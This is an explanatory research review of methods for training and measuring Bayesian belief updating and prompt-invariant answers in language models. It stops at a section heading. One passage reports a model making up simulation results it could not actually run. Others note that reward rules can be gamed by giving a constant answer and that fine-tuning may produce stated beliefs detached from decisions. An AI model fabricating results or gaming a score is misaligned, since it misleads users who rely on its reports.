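# Training language models to update beliefs like a Bayesian and consistently across prompts

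## What coherent belief change requires of a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train these networks on very large collections of text, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask them many questions that have no certain answer, such as whether a patient has a disease or which of three flights a customer would prefer. To be useful for such questions, a model needs something like a degree of confidence, and it needs to change that confidence as information comes in. Language models often fail to change their answers when relevant evidence arrives, and they often do change them when only the phrasing of the question changes or when the user gives a hint.

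Several lines of research try to correct these faults through training. In this work, a model's belief in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim, which implies nothing about consciousness or understanding. The model should change this probability by the right amount when it receives evidence (Bayesian updating) and keep it the same when the prompt changes in ways that carry no evidence (prompt invariance). Training hard for one of these can easily damage the other, because Bayesian updating requires the model to respond to changes in its input and prompt invariance requires it to ignore them. The model therefore has to learn which changes carry evidence.

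### Moving by the right amount

Bayes' rule fixes the right amount. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence.

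Suppose a manager asks a model how likely a software release is to miss its Friday deadline, and the model gives 0.30. A tester then reports a serious bug. Such reports precede 80 percent of releases that slip and 40 percent of those that ship on time. Multiplying each rate by the matching prior probability gives 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 for a missed deadline and 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28 for an on-time release. The posterior probability of missing the deadline is therefore 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46, so the release is still slightly more likely than not to ship on time.

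The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The prior odds that the release slips are 3 to 7. The evidence is twice as probable if the release slips as if it doesn't, and multiplying the odds by this ratio of likelihoods gives 6 to 7. A second bug report, if it is independent of the first and has the same likelihoods, doubles the odds again to 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, write the rule in this repeated form, where each posterior serves as the prior for the next round. Bayes' rule already contains one kind of invariance, because multiplication gives the same product in any order and an ideal reasoner therefore reaches the same posterior whichever report it reads first.

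*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) separates Bayes' theorem, which relates probabilities to one another, from the norm that an agent ought to revise its beliefs accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents this norm as the principle of conditionalization, under which someone who becomes certain of E, and learns nothing else, should give H the probability they previously gave it on the supposition of E. The condition that they learn nothing else is important for language models because a prompt always presents the bug report in some particular wording, perhaps with the manager's own guess attached, and the model conditions on all of it.

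### Holding still when nothing evidential has changed

In theory, the same rule implies prompt invariance. If a feature of the prompt is equally probable whether or not the release slips, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A reasoner with the right likelihoods would therefore ignore paraphrasing without separate training, but a language model is not guaranteed to do so.

A second manager might ask about the same release in other words, such as "What are the chances the team doesn't make Friday?" If this wording elicits a prior of 0.50, then after the same bug report the products are 0.40 and 0.20, and the posterior is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. The first manager is told that the release will probably ship on time and the second that it probably won't, even though both updates obey Bayes' rule exactly. The answers conflict because the model treats the wording of the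 question as evidence. The change in wording shifts the prior odds by a factor of 7/3, which is more than the factor of 2 supplied by the bug report.

Better updating would not fix this. Each further piece of evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number, so they always differ by a factor of 7/3. The probabilities do get closer (after five such reports they are 0.93 and 0.97), but only because both are approaching 1. Bayes' rule does not determine whether to start from 0.30 or 0.50, so something else has to make the starting points agree.

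A model can also fail in the opposite way, by outputting 0.40 whatever anyone tells it. It gets a perfect score on a test of prompt invariance because its answer is the same under every paraphrase, but with these likelihoods it should have updated from 0.40 to 0.57. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) makes the general point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. The forecasts are absurd but perfectly coherent, because a single probability distribution can produce them all. A consistency score alone rewards ignoring evidence as much as good judgement, which is a risk for any method that trains on such a score.

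### The sure loss

The classic argument for calling the disagreement between 0.30 and 0.50 an error is that a trader could use it to take money from the model whatever happens. In this argument, a ticket pays one dollar if the release slips, and the model will buy or sell the ticket at a price equal to its probability. The trader sells the model a ticket for $0.50 under the second wording and buys an identical one from it for $0.30 under the first. If the release slips, the model collects a dollar on the ticket it bought and pays a dollar on the one it sold. If the release ships on time, neither ticket pays. Either way, the model loses $0.20.

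A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. Andrews and Sarkar build on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book against it exists. They divide the guaranteed profit by the total amount staked, so the two tickets score 0.10 on their scale. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, borrows the phrase "law of one price" for the requirement that a claim have the same price under every wording. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes coherence across independent chats from the weaker property of coherence within a single chat, where the model can see its earlier answer and simply match it. The two managers never see each other's conversations, so they are an example of the harder case of coherence across chats.

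An old objection to Dutch book arguments is that a respondent who never bets has nothing to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* accepts much of this, noting that the loss is only potential, that an agent can refuse the bets, and that a trader who took the opposite side of each one would give the incoherent agent a guaranteed gain. De Finetti and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who originated the argument, both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and this reading withstands the objection better than a prediction that the agent will lose money. The 0.20 is the difference between two answers to the same question. A developer can compute it, or train a model to reduce it, without labelled outcomes such as whether the release slipped.

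### Where wording effects can come from

Dragonevskiy also gives a mechanism by which ordinary training on text can produce the fault even when the training succeeds completely. In the example, two writers each produce half of a corpus. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. The first uses style one with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and the second uses style two with the same probability, where ρ > 0. Because text in style one is more likely to come from the first writer, a perfect predictor of this corpus gives the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 after style one and (1 − ρ)/2 after style two. With ρ = 0.2, the prices are 0.60 and 0.40, so a trader can buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one and make 0.20 per ticket. Training on more text of the same kind does not close this gap, since 0.60 and 0.40 are the correct predictions of what these writers write.

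The mathematics is elementary, as Dragonevskiy concedes, and no real corpus looks like this, so the theorem describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate its size. Still, it correctly identifies the source of the difficulty. Style is evidence for a program whose job is to continue text, because it indicates who is writing. But when a manager asks an assistant about the release, the phrasing is the manager's free choice and has no bearing on the release. Standard training rewards continuing text and never compares one claim across two wordings. The deployer therefore has to decide which prompts count as the same question, and the law of one price applies only across those prompts. That decision is easy for paraphrases but much harder when a user states an opinion, which may or may not be evidence.

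### Four ways to read a belief

All of this assumes that there is a probability to inspect. Researchers can ask the model to state it or infer it from the model's choices. They can also read the model's token probabilities, for example by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, or examine its activations, the values that the network's internal units take while it processes a prompt.

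*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) distinguishes verbalized confidence, which the model states in its answer, from token confidence, which is read from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and notes that studies disagree about which is the better guide. When a question has a short list of possible answers, a researcher can compute token confidence exactly from the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, as *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) does. The two measures are closely related because a stated number is also made of one or more tokens, and the model draws it from a probability distribution over the numbers it might have given, as *ConfTuner* (2025) explains. A model that puts 0.6 on the token "30" and 0.4 on "50" can therefore report 30 percent on one run and 50 percent on another, even if the prompt's wording stays the same. The answer format can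 also hide small changes in confidence. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten named classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale, so a shift from 0.41 to 0.49 would leave the answer at "Less than even".

Choices are an even coarser measure of belief. If a bet wins two points when the release slips and loses one point when it doesn't, anyone who cares only about expected points should accept when the probability of a slip exceeds one third. A belief of 0.30 therefore leads to a refusal and a belief of 0.46 to an acceptance. At even odds both beliefs lead to a refusal, so the choice doesn't distinguish them. A central worry for Tsvilodub and colleagues is that many beliefs lead to the same choice, so a model can choose exactly as a Bayesian would while holding different beliefs. Smolin and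 Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that the two-to-one bet has equivalents. An instruction to act above a probability of one third sets the same threshold, and so does an instruction to count a missed event as twice as bad as a false alarm. Prompt invariance extends to these framings too, at least for a risk-neutral decision-maker. A model that acts under the instruction but refuses the bet might be incoherent, or it might have something like an aversion to gambling.

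Researchers usually study activations with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activation values fitted on labelled examples to predict some quantity, such as the posterior an ideal reasoner would hold. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares a probe's reading with signals in the output, such as how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that the labels bring in outside information, so it is hard to be sure that the probe recovers the model's belief rather than something the researcher taught the probe to compute. A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Wu constructs two toy programs that hold the same posterior and report it identically, but only one uses it to classify new cases.

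The four readings can disagree for ordinary reasons. A choice depends on preference as well as belief, and a token probability mixes the model's confidence in a claim with its habits about which word comes next. A stated number may be a separate piece of learned text, and Yamin and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may teach a model to state distorted probabilities while something else governs its decisions. They propose two conditions for treating a report as the belief behind a model's actions. The report should contain all the model's information about the outcome that bears on its decision, so that once the report is known, the action gives no further information about the outcome. The actions should also change systematically as the report changes. Smolin and Wilder are less strict. They treat belief as a hidden variable that every output reflects with some noise, so an observer can attribute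 a belief to a model even if no single answer expresses it exactly. Under either approach, a claim that a model updated its belief needs to specify which reading it refers to.

### Updating in a conversation and changing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds to text. They normally stay fixed during a conversation. The model's probabilities change because its context, the text it receives as input, grows. The context includes the model's own earlier answers, which can also change the probabilities. Smolin and Wilder distinguish between a model, which is a set of weights, and an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text. The bug report raises the probability in one instance from 0.30 to 0.46, but a new conversation starts again at 0.30.

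Training changes a model's weights and so affects every later instance. Bayesian updating here means updating within the context, and the training methods change the weights so that the model does this correctly. Wu warns that in-context predictions matching Bayes' rule are no evidence that training was itself a Bayesian revision of the weights. If a developer trains a model on the histories of a thousand late releases and its forecasts improve, the model may have learned to weigh bug reports properly, or it may now start every conversation with a 0.70 probability that the release will be late. The latter is a new prior, and it will make forecasts worse at a company that ships on time.

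### The tools of training

The simplest way to change a model's weights is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies prompts with target answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to make those answers more probable. What the model learns depends on the targets, which might be correct answers, the recommendations of an ideal reasoner or the model's own replies to a cleaner prompt. Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model produces answers, a scoring rule assigns each a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This suits cases where a good answer is easier to score than to write. It also lets the model find any shortcut the scoring rule allows. For example, if the rule rewards only agreement between answers, the model can score well by always answering 0.40.

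Distillation trains one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may copy only the teacher's final answers, or it may match the teacher's full probability distribution, which carries more information: "0.46" tells the student something that "it will probably ship on time" leaves out. Teacher and student can also be the same model under two different prompts. To measure how far one distribution lies from another, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

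$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is zero when P and Q agree and grows as Q gives little probability to things that P makes likely. Between the managers' two posteriors, with 0.46 as P and 0.67 as Q, it comes to about 0.089. With the roles reversed it is about 0.085, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense, and it matters which distribution serves as the reference. The same quantity often appears in reinforcement learning as a penalty that keeps the trained model near its earlier behaviour.

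Chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. It lets the model do the calculation above step by step, and because the text becomes part of the context, it can change the probabilities that follow. Two instances given the same prompt may reason differently and reach different beliefs. Training can target the reasoning, the final answer or both.

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments train low-rank adapters instead. The developer freezes the original weights and adds to a weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, and training adjusts only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or under one percent. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

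## How coherence is measured, and how models do without special training

Different measures of how well a model updates its beliefs can give different results for the same model. Some compare the model's posterior with a correct one, and others only compare the model's answers with each other. Most of the results below are for models that weren't specifically trained to update well, so they provide a baseline for judging whether such training helps.

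### Distance from a known posterior

The most direct test uses a problem whose posterior can be computed exactly and measures how far the model's answer is from it. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after t flips with n heads the correct probability of heads on the next flip is (n + 1)/(t + 2), so eight heads in ten flips give 9/12, or 0.75. They tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights, reading each model's belief from its token probabilities over a run of 100 flips. The smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. Both kinds usually moved in the right direction, so a test that checked only direction would have missed these errors.

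An exact posterior exists only if the researcher has fixed the prior and the likelihoods, and comparing a model's answer with it is fair only if the model has the same information. In another *BayesBench* task, the model has to infer a user's type from film ratings. It sees only each type's average rating per film, while the reference calculation uses the full distribution of ratings, so Samanta and colleagues expect some gap even from a good reasoner. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem. Its prompts list past cases with up to five yes/no features and an outcome, and the true probability depends only on how many features are present. When the researchers recomputed the reference based on which features were present instead of how many, the measured error fell. Some of the apparent bad updating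 was probably a different but reasonable guess about the rule behind the data.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* avoids this problem by including everything needed to calculate the correct posterior in the prompt. Its ProteinWorld task uses invented proteins, so the model can't rely on memory. The prompt states a prior over the proteins, how each protein's attributes are distributed and the experimental results so far, and the model must output a probability for every protein. In one small example with four equally likely proteins, a single measurement leaves two plausible candidates, with correct posterior probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 0.643 and 0.357 with its reasoning mode off. It favoured the right candidate, but at odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. The KL divergence from the correct posterior is about 0.32.

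All five models in the main experiment made large errors of this kind when they answered without reasoning. The errors mattered because each model also chose which experiment to run next. By the end, the models put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein, on average, than an ideal Bayesian agent did.

With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.967 and 0.033 in the small example and matched the ideal agent throughout the full task. The models wrote out the likelihoods, multiplied and normalised. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or answers cut off by the length limit. The models also used thousands of tokens rechecking correct results.

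In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihoods have no closed formula, and reasoning alone was not enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and made up the results. It gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose true posterior was about 0.26. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it gave zero to two proteins that should have had 0.16 and 0.26. Zero is an especially bad error because no later evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule. Once the model could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation, and all four of its probabilities were within 0.015 of the reference.

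### Coherence with the model's own numbers

Most real questions have no reference posterior. A researcher can still ask the model for its prior and its likelihoods, combine them by Bayes' rule, and compare the result with the posterior the model gives. This comparison measures internal coherence and doesn't require correct answers. *BASIL* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to study sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user.

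Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used token probabilities to test whether models update as the theorem requires. In one example, a speaker names a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They used the model's own likelihoods to calculate how far the sentence should shift the log odds between the two names, then compared this with the actual shift. The correlation between expected and observed shifts was 0.74 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it rose with model size.

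A correlation shows only that larger expected shifts go with larger observed ones. For the same model, the slope of observed on expected shifts was 0.46, where a perfect Bayesian would have 1. With that slope, a model that should double the odds of a late release after the bug report in the earlier example would multiply them by about 1.37, raising its probability from 0.30 to 0.37 instead of 0.46. All the models, which had at most 15 billion weights and no training to follow instructions, updated too little by this measure. The shortfall was greater when the evidence was an improbable piece of text, so the slope may partly reflect how models predict long strings.

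*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests internal coherence with the game of 20 Questions. The model judges how well each candidate animal fits the answers so far, and these judgments are compared with a reference posterior computed from the model's own probability of each answer for each animal. Without reasoning, the two diverged after a few questions, but with reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten. The test doesn't measure accuracy, so a model could match its reference posterior perfectly even if its beliefs about the animals were wrong.

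### The Martingale Score

Another test, which needs neither likelihoods nor correct answers, checks the martingale property, the requirement that the expected change in a model's probability be zero. Suppose a model gives the release a 0.30 chance of slipping and is about to learn whether the tester found a serious bug. With the earlier likelihoods, there is a 0.52 chance of a bug report, which would raise the probability to 0.46, and a 0.48 chance of no report, which would lower it to 0.125. The weighted average of the two results is 0.30, the same as the starting probability. If the average were higher, the model should have started with a higher probability.

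He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, check it with a regression across many questions,

$$b_{\text{posterior}} - b_{\text{prior}} = M\,b_{\text{prior}} + c + \text{error}$$

where the slope M is the score. Say a model starts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions and ends at 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86. The changes are −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06, so each extra 0.2 of prior adds 0.04 to the change, and M is 0.2. The model moves further towards whichever side it already favoured, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs tend to drift back towards the middle.

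A score of zero is weak evidence of good judgement. *From Drift to Coherence* describes the martingale property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning, and a badly informed model can easily meet it. A model that gives low probabilities to true claims and high ones to false claims, and never changes them, scores exactly zero. A model that moves its probabilities up or down by 0.05 on a coin toss also scores zero on average.

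The score can also penalize a model that updates perfectly. The martingale property averages over the evidence that the model's priors predict, but the regression uses the evidence that actually arrives, and these differ when the priors are badly calibrated. Suppose that 80 percent of the claims to which a model assigns a probability of 0.6 are true, and only 20 percent of those to which it assigns 0.4. For each claim, the model then reads a report that is right 75 percent of the time and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Its beliefs move on average from 0.6 to 0.648 and from 0.4 to 0.352, so M is about 0.48, entirely because the priors are too close to 0.5.

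He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and acceptance decisions for papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Of the 54 scores for chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 were positive. The average was 0.103 for contested opinions, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.037 for forecasts. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect can build up over a long answer. Telling the model to think critically made almost no difference overall. When two copies of a model debated the forecasts instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

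The Martingale Score is most strongly linked to accuracy in forecasting. Accuracy there is measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better and always answering 0.5 earns 0.25. In the chain-of-thought forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly under 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a Brier score above 0.25. This is a correlation across experimental conditions, and ignorance of the subject could cause both entrenched reasoning and poor forecasts. For paper reviews, He and colleagues concede that they did not show the link.

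To measure belief, the study had a second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and give its own probability for the claim after each step. The score therefore tracks how the reasoning would change an independent reader's probability, which may differ from the one the reasoning model would state. In an odd result that the paper's account of entrenchment doesn't explain, all three negative chain-of-thought scores came from paper reviews under a prompt that ordered the models to argue only for what they already believed.

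These models are now old, and He and colleagues did not systematically study reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek R1, which has such training, was the least entrenched. The newer *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite problem in reasoning models that received new data as they searched for good biochemical candidates. Every model overreacted to the data on every dataset, whether the researchers read beliefs from the reasoning or from the candidates chosen. The difference in task may explain much of the conflict. A model thinking aloud gets no new facts and can only elaborate on its first opinion, so neither result shows how the same model would behave in the other setting.

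### Agreement across rewordings

Researchers usually measure prompt invariance by the agreement rate, the share of reworded questions that get the same answer. When the answers are probabilities, they must also decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. *From Prompts to Posteriors* counts any difference as disagreement. It uses ten pairs of reworded forecasting questions, ten pairs in which one question negates the other, and ten series in which each event contains the next.

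The models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule when the questions were asked in separate chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 percent chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10 percent chance of a death toll in "four figures". It gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan and an 88 percent chance that it would do neither. It also gave a higher probability to Nvidia's share price closing below $140 than below $150. When the questions were asked in a single chat, violations fell to 10 percent of scenarios for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

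The rate across chats probably overstates the effect of wording. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so they would sometimes disagree even when the wording was identical, and a fair test would subtract that disagreement. Some of the paired questions also differ in meaning. One asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal voting and the other whether they will "strike down" the restrictions, but a temporary injunction can block a restriction without striking it down. Qwen 2.5 gave 70 percent to blocking and 60 percent to striking down, which is coherent, but the paper lists it as a violation. Training a model to give the same answer to both questions in such pairs would teach it to ignore a difference in meaning.

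### Recent reasoning models on harder evidence

Sun and colleagues gave their lists of past cases to three of the strongest recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With reasoning on, all three reported the right beliefs and chose the best actions when there was one feature or none. With five features, Claude and Gemini scored lower, mainly because their beliefs were wrong. Without reasoning, even when the prompt stated the probability, GPT-5.5 picked the action it implied only 87 to 90 percent of the time.

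Updating on scientific evidence is much harder because nobody supplies the likelihoods. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models up to 16 published results and asked for the probability of a related biological hypothesis, such as that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a certain cancer cell line. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at high reasoning effort, ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5.

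Part of that poor result comes from the prior. The researchers had balanced the data so that exactly half the hypotheses were true, and the models' probabilities were too low, though it isn't unreasonable to expect most such hypotheses to fail. Telling the models to start from 0.5 modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

Igoe and colleagues therefore also measure the updates separately from the prior. They compare the change in a model's log odds after each result, called the weight of evidence, with how often the hypotheses proved true among cases with similar starting beliefs. If a model quadruples its odds on evidence that only justifies doubling them, the slope of this comparison is one half. They report slopes below 1, meaning that the models overreacted, and they also found that the updates depended on the order of the results. Imran and colleagues put the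 model's update on the other axis, so a slope below 1 in their work would mean that the model updated too little.

Order effects also appear in mock trials. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly followed Bayes' rule, but the probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence came after strong evidence. Instructing the models to update by Bayes' rule did not remove the effect.

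Models can also underreact to new evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when they learn of an exception, and finds significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. In one set of turns where new information weakened the conclusion, GPT-5 mini recognised the weakening 95 percent of the time but revised its answer correctly only 20 percent of the time.

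### What a training study has to measure

Measuring accuracy alone would miss most of these faults. In the small ProteinWorld example, Gemma 4 31B picks the right protein with or without reasoning, so a test that scores only the top answer gives full credit to both a belief of 0.643 and a belief of 0.967. Accuracy can also rise because training has shifted the model's prior. A study therefore needs to measure the model's belief before any evidence and after each piece, and should compare update sizes among cases that start from similar beliefs.

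The test problems should include priors and likelihoods that were absent from training. For example, if a tester's reports become less reliable, the same report should change the model's estimate less. A model that has only learned to add 16 points to its estimate for every reported bug will fail. The test should include changes that carry no evidence, such as rewording the prompt or reordering independent reports. It should also repeat identical prompts to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Scoring the same model on both kinds of change shows whether it became more stable by ignoring evidence.

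A model's beliefs and choices need separate scores. Sun and colleagues split the loss from a bad decision into the loss from acting on the model's stated belief instead of the true posterior, and the amount the model's actual choice adds to or subtracts from that loss. When they rewarded a model only for good decisions, its decisions improved without a matching improvement in its stated beliefs.

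Finally, the trained and untrained models should have the same tools and be allowed the same amount of reasoning. Turning on reasoning changed Gemma 4 31B's answer from 0.643 to the correct 0.967 without changing its weights, so training could produce the same gain merely by leading a model to write out longer calculations.

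## Training on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner

One way to teach a model to update its beliefs is to write a program that updates correctly and train the model to copy its answers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this with a simulated travel assistant in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in March 2025 and was published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Surprisingly, a teacher that often gave the wrong answer worked better than one that was always right.

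### The flight task

An assistant and a simulated user talk for five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. The user then says which flight they would have chosen. The user never describes their preferences, so the assistant has to infer them from these choices.

Each user has a weight for each of the four features. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, +1 means a strong preference for expensive ones, and 0 means that the user doesn't care. The weights can also be −0.5 or 0.5. Five possible weights on four features make 625 combinations, and leaving out the user who is indifferent to everything gives 624 simulated users. With the features scaled to run from 0 to 1, a user with weights θ gives flight *o* the score

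$$r(o;\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \theta_k\,\phi_k(o)$$

where φ_k(*o*) is the flight's value on feature *k*, and chooses the flight with the highest score.

The teacher is a program that Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by giving all 624 candidate users the same probability. The likelihood of an observed choice is 1 if a user with those weights would have made it and 0 otherwise. Each choice therefore eliminates some candidates, and the program rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. It then averages the weights of the remaining candidates and recommends the flight that scores highest on those averages.

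A simplified example with two features, price and duration, and four possible users shows how this works. Each feature runs from 0 (cheapest or shortest) to 1. In the first round, flight A has a price of 0.1 and a duration of 0.9, flight B has 0.5 and 0.4, and flight C has 0.9 and 0.1. In the second round, flight D has 0.2 and 0.8, flight E has 0.4 and 0.1, and flight F has 0.9 and 0.3.

| Possible user | Price weight | Duration weight | Choice in round 1 | Choice in round 2 |
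|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about a low price | −1 | 0 | A | D |
| Wants cheap, mildly prefers short | −1 | −0.5 | A | E |
| Wants cheap, mildly prefers long | −1 | +0.5 | A | D |
| Cares only about a short flight | 0 | −1 | C | E |

Suppose the real user wants a cheap flight and mildly prefers a short one. All four candidates start with a probability of 0.25. The user chooses flight A, which has a likelihood of 1 for the three candidates who want cheap flights and 0 for the one who cares only about duration. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and dividing by their sum gives the three remaining candidates a probability of one third each. Their average weights are −1 for price and 0 for duration, so in the second round the Assistant recommends D, the cheapest flight.

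That recommendation is wrong, because the real user scores D at −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6 and E at −0.4 − 0.05 = −0.45, and so prefers E. It was still a good guess, because two of the three remaining candidates would have chosen D. The user's choice of E rules out those two, which leaves the real user with a probability of 1.

After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without revealing the answers. Random guessing would match the user's choice 33 percent of the time. The Bayesian Assistant matched it 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. It falls short of 100 percent mainly because five choices are usually consistent with several candidates. When the researchers picked flights that made each choice highly informative, its accuracy was almost perfect.

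A program that recommended the flight most likely to be the user's choice could score slightly higher than the 81 percent that Qiu and colleagues treat as an upper bound. Suppose the only candidates left are the user who cares only about price and the one who cares only about duration, each with probability one half, and the options are flights A, B and C. The average weights are −0.5 and −0.5, which give A and C a score of −0.5 and B a score of −0.45. The Assistant therefore recommends B, which neither user would choose. B is the best compromise for pleasing the user on average, but the test counts only exact matches.

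### How untrained models did

Most language models barely improved as the conversation went on. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37 percent after both the first and fifth rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 51 percent. The best untrained model was Llama 3 70B, which reached 58 percent, the same as the Assistant's score after one round. People paid to play the assistant improved from 39 to 47 percent.

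Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to improve Gemma's recommendations without training it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its final score only to 39 percent, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds left it at 37 percent. They also described the Bayesian Assistant's posterior in the prompt, so Gemma no longer had to infer what the user wanted, but it still scored only 38 percent. The untrained model was therefore bad both at working out the user's preferences and at choosing a flight to match them, and training on recommendations could improve either ability.

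These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and none was trained to reason at length as more recent models are. A current model might do much better on the flight task before any special training, since Gemma 4 31B matched an ideal agent on ProteinWorld (previous section) once its reasoning mode was on.

### What the training did

Qiu and colleagues generated training data from ten conversations between the Bayesian Assistant and each of the 624 users, or 6,240 in total. In Bayesian teaching, they fine-tuned three small open models on this data to predict the Assistant's recommendation in each round from the conversation so far. The data didn't include the Assistant's probabilities. For comparison, they also tried oracle teaching, in which the assistant is given the user's preferences from the start and always recommends the right flight. Each training run took about an hour on four H100 processors.

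The table gives accuracy in percent after the first round and after the fifth.

| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |
| *Bayesian Assistant, for reference* | 58 → 81 | | |

After Bayesian teaching, Gemma scored within five points of the Assistant and well above every untrained model in the study, including Llama 3 70B. Its improvement between rounds is a better sign that it had learned to use evidence. Gemma gained 19 points from the first round to the fifth, compared with 23 for the Assistant and none for Gemma before training. A model that had only become better at matching flights to one fixed idea of what people like would have scored about the same in every round.

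Models trained this way also made the same recommendation as the Assistant about 80 percent of the time, including when the Assistant was wrong. When Tsvilodub and colleagues retested the same Gemma models, agreement was 84 percent after Bayesian teaching and 69 percent after oracle teaching. Shuffling the order of the user's earlier choices made no significant difference to either, as Bayes' rule requires.

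The flight results are limited because the training and test conversations covered the same 624 users, so only the flights were new. A model could have done well partly by learning to recognise these 624 types of customer. The transfer tasks are a better check on this possibility because their features and preferences are different.

A good Bayesian should also learn more from some choices than from others. Qiu and colleagues measured a choice's informativeness by how much it raises the log of the probability the Assistant gives to the user's true weights. In the worked example, the first choice raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.29 in the log, and the second raises it from 1/3 to 1, a gain of 1.10. Untrained Gemma did no better after informative choices than after uninformative ones. Both kinds of training made it sensitive to the difference, Bayesian teaching more so.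 But past a certain point, more informative choices gave the trained models no further benefit, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models only approximate Bayesian inference.

### Why a fallible teacher worked better

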